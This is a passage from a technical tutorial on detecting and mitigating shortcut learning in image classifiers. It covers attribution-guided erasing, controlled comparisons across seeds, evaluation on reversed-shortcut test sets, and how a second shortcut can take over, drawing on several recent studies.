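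If every cow stands on grass and no other pictures are available, we cannot identify the right λ from the data and labels alone, just as we could not distinguish Model B from its reversed version. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) make the same point in *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation*, using birds that always appear on matching backgrounds. Generating more pictures as SAGE does would not help, because that method reproduces combinations already present in each class.

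The engineer can still limit the harm from a wrong choice, for example by computing masks for the held-out photographs once, with the ERM network, and using those masks to compare every λ. Suppose the comparison gives the following results.

| λ | Accuracy on intact photographs | Loss on erased photographs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.0% | 0.90 |
| 0.1 | 95.0% | 0.55 |
| 0.3 | 94.8% | 0.38 |
| 1 | 94.5% | 0.35 |
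| 3 | 92.7% | 0.34 |

If the engineer will accept losing at most one point of accuracy on intact photographs, λ = 3 is too high. Raising λ from 0.3 to 1 barely reduces the erased loss, so 0.3 is a reasonable choice. Someone still has to inspect the masks first to check whether they cover the cows.

Part of that inspection can be automated. Liu and colleagues give CLIP a general word such as "bird" and compute a map of the regions that match it. The word is too general to identify the kind of bird, but it distinguishes birds from backgrounds. An engineer could use these maps to exclude photographs whose masks fall mainly on the animal, then tune λ on the rest.

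## Testing the result and recognising failure

Suppose the retrained network recognises 86% of cows photographed away from grass, up from 80% before. The gain could come from erasing the grass, from training on pictures with holes of any kind, from longer training, or from chance. To tell these apart, the engineer has to train several networks that differ in one respect at a time and test them all on the same pictures.

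### Four networks with the same training budget

The comparison needs four networks. The first half of every training batch contains intact photographs, and only the second half differs.

| Network | Second half of each batch | What a difference from the row above measures |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | More intact photographs | – |
| Low-attribution | The first half again, with a low-scoring region erased | The effect of holes that leave the attended region visible |
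| Random | The first half again, with a random region erased | The effect of sometimes losing the attended region |
| Targeted | The first half again, with the attended region erased | The effect of aiming at the attended region |

All three erasing networks should use the same λ and holes of the same area, shape and fill. All four networks then process the same number of photographs. Computing the masks still takes extra time, so a fair test would also include intact and random networks trained for that much longer. The engineer should try the same number of settings for each network and choose among them by the same rule.

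Matching the area of the random holes is not enough if they cannot hide the cue, as happened with MaskTune's random windows and the blue corner square. A stricter control applies each photograph's mask to a different photograph, so the holes keep their shapes and usual positions but no longer depend on what the picture shows.

Results vary by chance with the starting weights and the order of the photographs. If every network runs with the same set of random seeds, the engineer can subtract one result from another within each seed, which removes some of the variation they share. If these differences have a standard deviation of 1 point, three seeds give a 95% confidence interval of about ±2.5 points, which is narrow enough to reveal a collapse but too wide to reveal a one-point gain. Ten seeds narrow the interval to about ±0.7 points.

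### The four networks on malware and photographs

Ebrahimi, Jureček and Stamp (2026) ran nearly this comparison in *CAM-Guided Saliency Cutout and Image-Based Malware Classification*. They used CIFAR-100 and a dataset of 17,000 malicious programs from 17 families, with each file's bytes drawn as a greyscale image.

They first trained an ordinary ResNet18 for each of three seeds, then scored every possible square window by its average value in that network's HiResCAM map. The low-saliency condition erased a window drawn from the lowest-scoring tenth, the high-saliency condition erased one from the highest-scoring tenth, and random cutout ignored the scores. Each network trained for 100 epochs on the original pictures plus four or eight erased copies of each. The table shows percentage accuracy on intact validation pictures for networks trained with four copies, averaged over the seeds. Without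 erasing, accuracy was 72.83% on malware and 62.65% on CIFAR-100.

| Area erased | Malware, low | Malware, random | Malware, high | CIFAR-100, low | CIFAR-100, random | CIFAR-100, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 70.94 | 70.87 | 70.66 | 62.88 | 62.76 | 60.80 |
| 10% | 71.02 | 70.88 | 70.42 | 63.51 | 62.26 | 58.85 |
| 20% | 71.08 | 70.62 | 69.68 | 63.05 | 59.47 | 54.07 |
| 30% | 71.43 | 71.55 | 69.54 | 59.95 | 53.98 | 47.26 |

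On CIFAR-100, accuracy was highest with low-saliency cutout, lower with random cutout and lowest with high-saliency cutout at every size. High-saliency cutout was worse than random cutout for every seed, size and number of copies. The saliency maps therefore did mark regions that mattered. On malware, all erasing reduced accuracy, and low-saliency and random cutout were hard to tell apart because the difference between them changed sign between seeds in six of eight comparisons.

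These results are bad for targeted erasing, but they come from an extreme version of it. Four erased copies for each original amount to an erasure weight λ of 4, and eight copies to a λ of 8. RelDrop, which beat random erasing on CIFAR-100, erased half of the pictures, for a λ of 1. It also started from pretrained networks and varied the size of its holes, so the lower weight may not fully explain its better result. Ebrahimi and colleagues also kept the same window for each copy throughout training, which limited the variety of erased pictures.

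The training budgets were also unequal. Because the number of epochs was fixed, a network trained with four copies took five times as many training steps as the ordinary network, and one trained with eight copies took nine times as many. This makes the malware result more damaging, since the network without erasing performed better with far less training.

Square regions may also suit malware poorly because a square in such a picture covers pieces of the file regardless of where its headers, code and data begin. Ebrahimi and colleagues suggest erasing within known sections of the file instead, and avoiding the padding.

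The study measures accuracy only on validation images from the same source as the training data, so the results show how much targeted erasing reduced accuracy, but not whether it reduced reliance on shortcuts.

### Pictures where the shortcut is absent or reversed

Measuring that reliance requires at least two further sets of test pictures. In the first, the shortcut is absent, as with a cow on a plain grey background. This tests whether the network can recognise the cow without help from the background. In the second, the shortcut is reversed, as with a cow on the sand that usually surrounds camels. This tests whether a misleading background makes the network misclassify the cow. A network can pass the easier first test and completely fail the second, as Model B did.

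A person can make both sets by cutting out animals and pasting them onto new backgrounds. However, pasting leaves visible edges, and any large edit can change the network's score. A placebo edit, such as pasting the cow onto a different pasture, helps control for these effects. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) tested which cues networks used. The original test compared each edit with small changes such as a crop, and it wrongly flagged 10 of 30 placebo edits as evidence of a shortcut. After Alavi added a placebo to the comparison, the test flagged none of 64 further placebo edits.

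Collecting photographs from more places may not be enough to expose a shortcut. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) considers a network that diagnoses chest X-rays from the patient's positioning instead of signs of disease. If positioning correlates with disease in every hospital that researchers can sample, the network passes every external test. Researchers would have to alter the image directly to expose the shortcut, for instance by adding signs of disease while keeping the positioning fixed.

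Worst-group accuracy combines these tests into one number, but the groups are often small. UrbanCars, a dataset of cars and other objects pasted onto backgrounds, has two shortcuts. According to *GRIT* (2025), both shortcuts indicate the wrong label in only 10 of the 4,000 training pictures for each label, and the test set has 125 pictures in each of eight groups. If a network's true accuracy were 80% in every group, each measured accuracy would have a standard error of 3.6 points, and the lowest of the eight would average about 75%. The engineer should therefore report accuracy for every group, along with overall accuracy, and look for differences that recur across seeds.

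The tests also need repeating after any further training. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) found, in experiments with artificial textures, that fine-tuning on data rich in shortcuts could undo earlier gains.

### Why heatmaps and erased pictures are weak evidence

New attribution maps can't replace these tests, because a map can look broader even when the shortcut is as strong as before. Suppose grass originally added 4 to the "cow" score and the cow's head added 1, so the head supplied a fifth of the total. If training raises the head's contribution to 3, its share grows to 43% and the map looks much broader, but the grass still contributes 4. On a picture where the background counts against "cow" just as strongly, the score is 3 − 4 = −1, and the network still misclassifies the cow.

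Maps can also highlight the usual location of a cue when the cue is absent. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) includes an exercise in which a network learns that a white square in the corner means "automobile". Its accuracy was 98.0% with the square and 63.0% without it. On pictures without the square, the Grad-CAM map still peaked in the same corner 92% of the time, compared with 56% for a plain gradient map. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) warns that maps may also not reveal a shortcut in every picture even when the network uses it consistently, so a few maps that show no shortcut are weak evidence that the network doesn't use one.

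Higher accuracy on erased pictures does not show how the network behaves when the shortcut is misleading, because the shortcut is missing from those pictures if the mask worked. In Model B, tuning on erased inputs alone left the shortcut's weight unchanged. The network may also have found a second shortcut, adapted to the fill, or learned to infer the label from the outline of the hole.

Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, tested whether better-looking explanations come with better behaviour. They pasted pictures of clothing onto CIFAR-10 photographs and added one of three shortcuts: a coloured square in the corner, a background related to the label, or a tint over the whole picture. The shortcut matched the label in 50%, 80% or 95% of training pictures. They kept that correlation in one test set and assigned the shortcut at random in another.

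They added four different terms to the training loss, each using an exact outline of the clothing:

- Sufficiency replaces everything outside the clothing with the average colour and keeps the label.
- Uncertainty covers the clothing and trains the network to give every class the same probability.
- Invariance penalises attribution outside the clothing.
- Alignment rewards an attribution map that matches the outline.

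Sufficiency amounts to complement-mask augmentation with a perfect mask over the background, while Invariance and Alignment act directly on the attribution map. The two map-based terms increased the share of attribution on the clothing by up to 14 percentage points on average, but raised accuracy by at most 1.6 points. Sufficiency raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points but improved the maps less. Dembinsky and colleagues chose each term's weight using the test set with random shortcuts, so these gains are probably somewhat too high.

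Reliance was also measured with two sets of pictures, one showing only the clothing and the other only the shortcut. Subtracting accuracy on the second from accuracy on the first shows which cue the network depends on more. For the corner square and strongly correlated backgrounds, Sufficiency shifted this balance towards the clothing. Both accuracies matter as well as the difference, because Uncertainty sometimes made the network worse at using the shortcut alone but often made it worse at recognising the clothing too.

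When backgrounds matched the label 95% of the time, Sufficiency improved accuracy under random backgrounds and increased reliance on the clothing. However, the maps from all six attribution methods became worse at ranking the pixels whose removal would change the prediction. If an engineer recomputes masks during training, the maps may therefore become less reliable as the network improves.

### When another shortcut takes over

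If the network still fails on reversed pictures, a second shortcut may be responsible. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) introduced the UrbanCars dataset to study this problem. The task is to tell city cars, such as sedans, from country vehicles, such as trucks. Each picture also has a city or country background and a second object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. The background and the object each match the label in 95% of training pictures, independently of each other.

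The table gives percentage accuracy, converted from the gaps Li and colleagues report. The first column is the average over all groups, weighted by their shares of the training data. The other columns give accuracy on pictures where one or both shortcuts mislead.

| Training method | Ordinary | Background misleads | Object misleads | Both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 97.6 | 82.3 | 86.4 | 28.4 |
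| Cutout | 97.8 | 82.0 | 87.4 | 26.4 |
| CutMix | 96.6 | 51.6 | 91.8 | 10.1 |
| GroupDRO with background labels | 96.0 | 91.8 | 69.1 | 39.5 |
| JTT after one epoch | 95.9 | 87.8 | 82.6 | 55.8 |
| JTT after two epochs | 94.6 | 71.3 | 89.3 | 42.5 |
| Last Layer Ensemble | 96.7 | 94.6 | 94.0 | 90.8 |

Reporting only worst-group accuracy can hide losses in other groups. With GroupDRO using background labels, accuracy rose by 11 points in the worst group, where both the background and the object are misleading, but fell by 17 points on pictures where only the object is misleading.

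The two JTT rows differ in how long the first network trained before JTT collected its mistakes. After one epoch, the ordinary network's predictions matched the background in 82.6% of pictures and the object in 60.6%. After two epochs, both figures were about 71%. JTT therefore corrected mainly for the background in one case and for the object in the other. One extra epoch of warm-up might likewise change which shortcut attribution masks cover.

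Last Layer Ensemble, Li and colleagues' own method, trains separate final layers on images with swapped backgrounds, swapped objects or no changes, and combines their predictions. The engineer has to know both shortcuts in advance. The comparison includes Cutout, which erases random regions, but no method that erases attended regions, so it does not measure how often complement-mask augmentation has this problem.

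Alavi explains why fixing one shortcut can make another look worse. In a simple linear model, a picture's score is the strength of the core cue, plus the strengths of the shortcuts that agree with the label, minus the strengths of those that contradict it. Randomising a shortcut in every training picture reduces its strength to zero and leaves the relative strengths of the others unchanged.

Suppose the cow has a strength of 2, the grass 3 and a fence 2.5. If only the fence misleads, the score is 2 + 3 − 2.5 = 2.5, and the network is right. Randomising the grass removes its contribution, which had offset the fence, so the score falls to 2 − 2.5 = −0.5 and the network is wrong. If both mislead, randomising the grass raises the score from −3.5 to −0.5. The worst case improves, but the network now fails in a milder case it used to get right.

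Model D behaved in the same way. Its fence had five times the weight of the core cue both before and after the grass was gone, but afterwards nothing opposed the fence. To distinguish this from growing reliance on the fence, the engineer can swap the fence alone and the cow alone, both before and after training, and compare how much each swap changes the score.

The pattern also appeared with real photographs. Alavi pasted birds onto land or water and added a watermark to some pictures as a second shortcut. Randomising only the background lowered accuracy on pictures with a misleading watermark from 97.3% to 93.5%, but raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 93.4%. Worst-group accuracy reached 98.2% when both shortcuts were randomised, but only 76.3% with randomly chosen edits on the same budget. This is good evidence that targeting helps when the edits are exact.

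These experiments altered every training picture. When Alavi altered only half of them in a simulation, the randomised shortcuts kept some weight and only 35% of the predicted drops occurred. Complement-mask augmentation also trains on intact pictures, so both the benefit and the side effect may be smaller.

An engineer looking for remaining shortcuts should measure changes in score, because a shortcut can affect the score without changing the predicted label. In a test with eight redundant shortcuts, altering one rarely changed the label because the other seven were enough to preserve it. A search based on labels found nothing in three of five runs, while a search based on scores found all eight.

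Alavi's method reached 94.1% worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars, compared with 20.0% for ERM, when it used the benchmark's own tools to swap backgrounds and objects. With edits from an image generator, it reached 72.0%. Across the three datasets where Alavi could check the accepted edits, only 14% to 43% of them changed the type of background. It is therefore worth checking that the first shortcut is gone before blaming a second one.

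### When the mask removes the only evidence

If erasing the attended region removes everything that identifies the cow, the network is like Model C, and its loss on held-out erased pictures stays high. Ordinary accuracy may fall too, and targeted erasing does worse than random erasing, as it did on CIFAR-100. If a new classifier trained only on erased pictures also does poorly on held-out erased pictures, the holes are too large or in the wrong place.

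A fill taken from another photograph can also add false evidence, such as a horse's head under the label "cow". Alavi calculated how many such pictures a linear classifier can tolerate before a misleading shortcut overrules the core cue. If the core cue is right with probability p and one remaining shortcut with probability r, the limit is

(p − r) / (2p − 1).

Each wrong label makes the core cue look less reliable. With p = 0.99 and r = 0.95, the core cue looks no better than the shortcut once about 4% of training pictures are mislabelled. If no shortcut remains, r is 0.5 and this limit rises to 50%.

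In the bird pictures, Alavi randomised the background, left the watermark in place, and gave 5% of training pictures a bird of the wrong class. Worst-group accuracy fell from 93.4% to 63.4%. The formula had predicted a tolerance of 10%, or 3% after correcting for one class making up only 21% of the pictures. So a small share of bad fills can undo most of the benefit.

### When the shortcut is spread over the whole picture

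Some shortcuts have no location to erase. Suppose one hospital's scanner gives every picture a faint blue tint, and that hospital treats most of the severe cases. Erasing a fifth of a picture leaves the tint in the other four fifths. If a network estimates the tint by averaging pixels with independent noise, its error grows by only about 12% (a factor of 1/√0.8), so a network that could already recognise the scanner will almost certainly still do so.

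Dembinsky and colleagues' results fit this expectation. Even with a perfect outline, Sufficiency helped less, and less consistently, against the tint than against the corner square or background, because the clothing itself was tinted and keeping it also kept the shortcut.

The clearest sign of failure is that a classifier can identify the scanner from erased pictures about as well as from intact ones. It would then be better to change the tint itself, for example by shifting each training picture's colours at random. Alavi randomised four shortcuts planted in pictures of cats and dogs, including a tint and a faint pattern over the whole picture. This raised worst-group accuracy from 0% to 70.9%, close to the 73% achievable from the animals alone.

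### When the shortcut and the core cue overlap

In other data, the shortcut is localised but shares its region with the core cue. *Deep Attention Reweighting* (2026) describes a benchmark in which the two cues partly overlap within the face. Erasing the shared region removes both cues, while erasing only the area around it leaves both in the image.

Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, developed a way to look for such overlap. They trained one network on biased data, another on roughly balanced data, and a third to predict the shortcut, such as the hospital a picture came from. A region counts as a shortcut region if the first network's map agrees with the third's there after allowing for the second's, and as a task region if it agrees with the second's after allowing for the third's. The method needs labels for the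 shortcut, so it can only test for one that somebody already suspects.

They then divided each test image into 256 cells and covered 32 shortcut cells, task cells or random cells. Covering task cells usually reduced accuracy most. Covering shortcut cells often left accuracy almost unchanged, but it did not reliably help the groups on which the network performed worst. It narrowed the gap between the best and worst groups for chest X-rays. The gap widened for Camelyon17, a collection of tissue samples from several medical centres, where the maps of shortcut and task regions were both widely spread. It also widened for one of the two networks tested on skin lesions, where the shortcut regions were sometimes close to the task regions or overlapped them.

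Even for birds on land and water, where shortcut and object have clear outlines, covering an eighth of the picture widened the gap, with much of the background still visible. Achara and colleagues covered regions only at test time and acknowledge that the covered cells may look unfamiliar to the network, so these results do not show what training on such pictures would achieve. They do suggest a check before training. If covering suspected shortcut regions harms every group more than covering random regions of equal size, the suspected regions probably contain core evidence too.

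### Ordinary penalties have the same difficulty

Other regularisers proposed against shortcuts fail under conditions similar to those in which complement-mask augmentation fails. In *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?*, Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo (2025) studied penalties on a model's weights. Their model combines features that experts know to be relevant with features from a pretrained network, which may be real causes or shortcuts. They did not test erasing.

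Suppose, for example, that the correct output is the sum of two core features, and a shortcut equals that sum in the training data. The model can fit the data with a weight of 1 on each core feature or a weight of 1 on the shortcut. An L1 penalty, the sum of the absolute weights, is 2 for the first solution and 1 for the second, so it favours the shortcut. An L2 penalty, the sum of the squared weights, favours a mix, with a weight of 2/3 on the shortcut and 1/3 on each core feature. Neither penalty depends on which feature will stop working.

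In Hong and colleagues' simulations, the penalties worked when the shortcut was correlated only with known causes, which L1 and L2 left unpenalised. Most failed when the shortcut was correlated with unknown causes or directly with the outcome. The exception penalised features more heavily if their estimated causal effects were smaller, but the researchers had specified that the shortcut's effect was almost zero. L2 sometimes increased dependence on the shortcut, although one of the paper's propositions states that L2 cannot increase the shortcut's weight.

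The results also depended on the penalty's strength. On coloured digits, suitable strengths reduced reliance on colour and improved predictions. On sentence pairs where negation words were the shortcut, strengths above 0.01 reduced the shortcut's weight but also made predictions worse. An engineer can check for this by plotting accuracy on reversed pictures against λ. If that accuracy never rises before ordinary accuracy drops, the method is probably weakening both cues.

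### Symptoms and checks

| Symptom | Likely cause | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted and random erasing do equally well | The map misses the cue, or any hole would help | Compare the drop in score from erasing marked and random regions |
| Results change sign between seeds | Too few runs or very small groups | Add seeds and report every group |
| Erased loss falls, but accuracy on reversed pictures does not rise | A second shortcut, adaptation to the fill, or a label readable from the mask | Swap the remaining cues one at a time, and train a classifier on the masks alone |
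| The worst group improves and another group gets worse | A second shortcut now has nothing to oppose it | Swap each cue separately and measure the change in score |
| Ordinary accuracy falls and held-out erased loss stays high | The mask covers the only evidence | Train a new classifier on erased pictures and inspect the masks |
| A classifier can still identify the scanner from erased pictures | The shortcut is spread over the whole picture | Randomise the tint and retrain |
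| Covering the suspected shortcut harms every group | The shortcut and core cue overlap | Compare with random regions of equal size, and look for pictures where the cues disagree |
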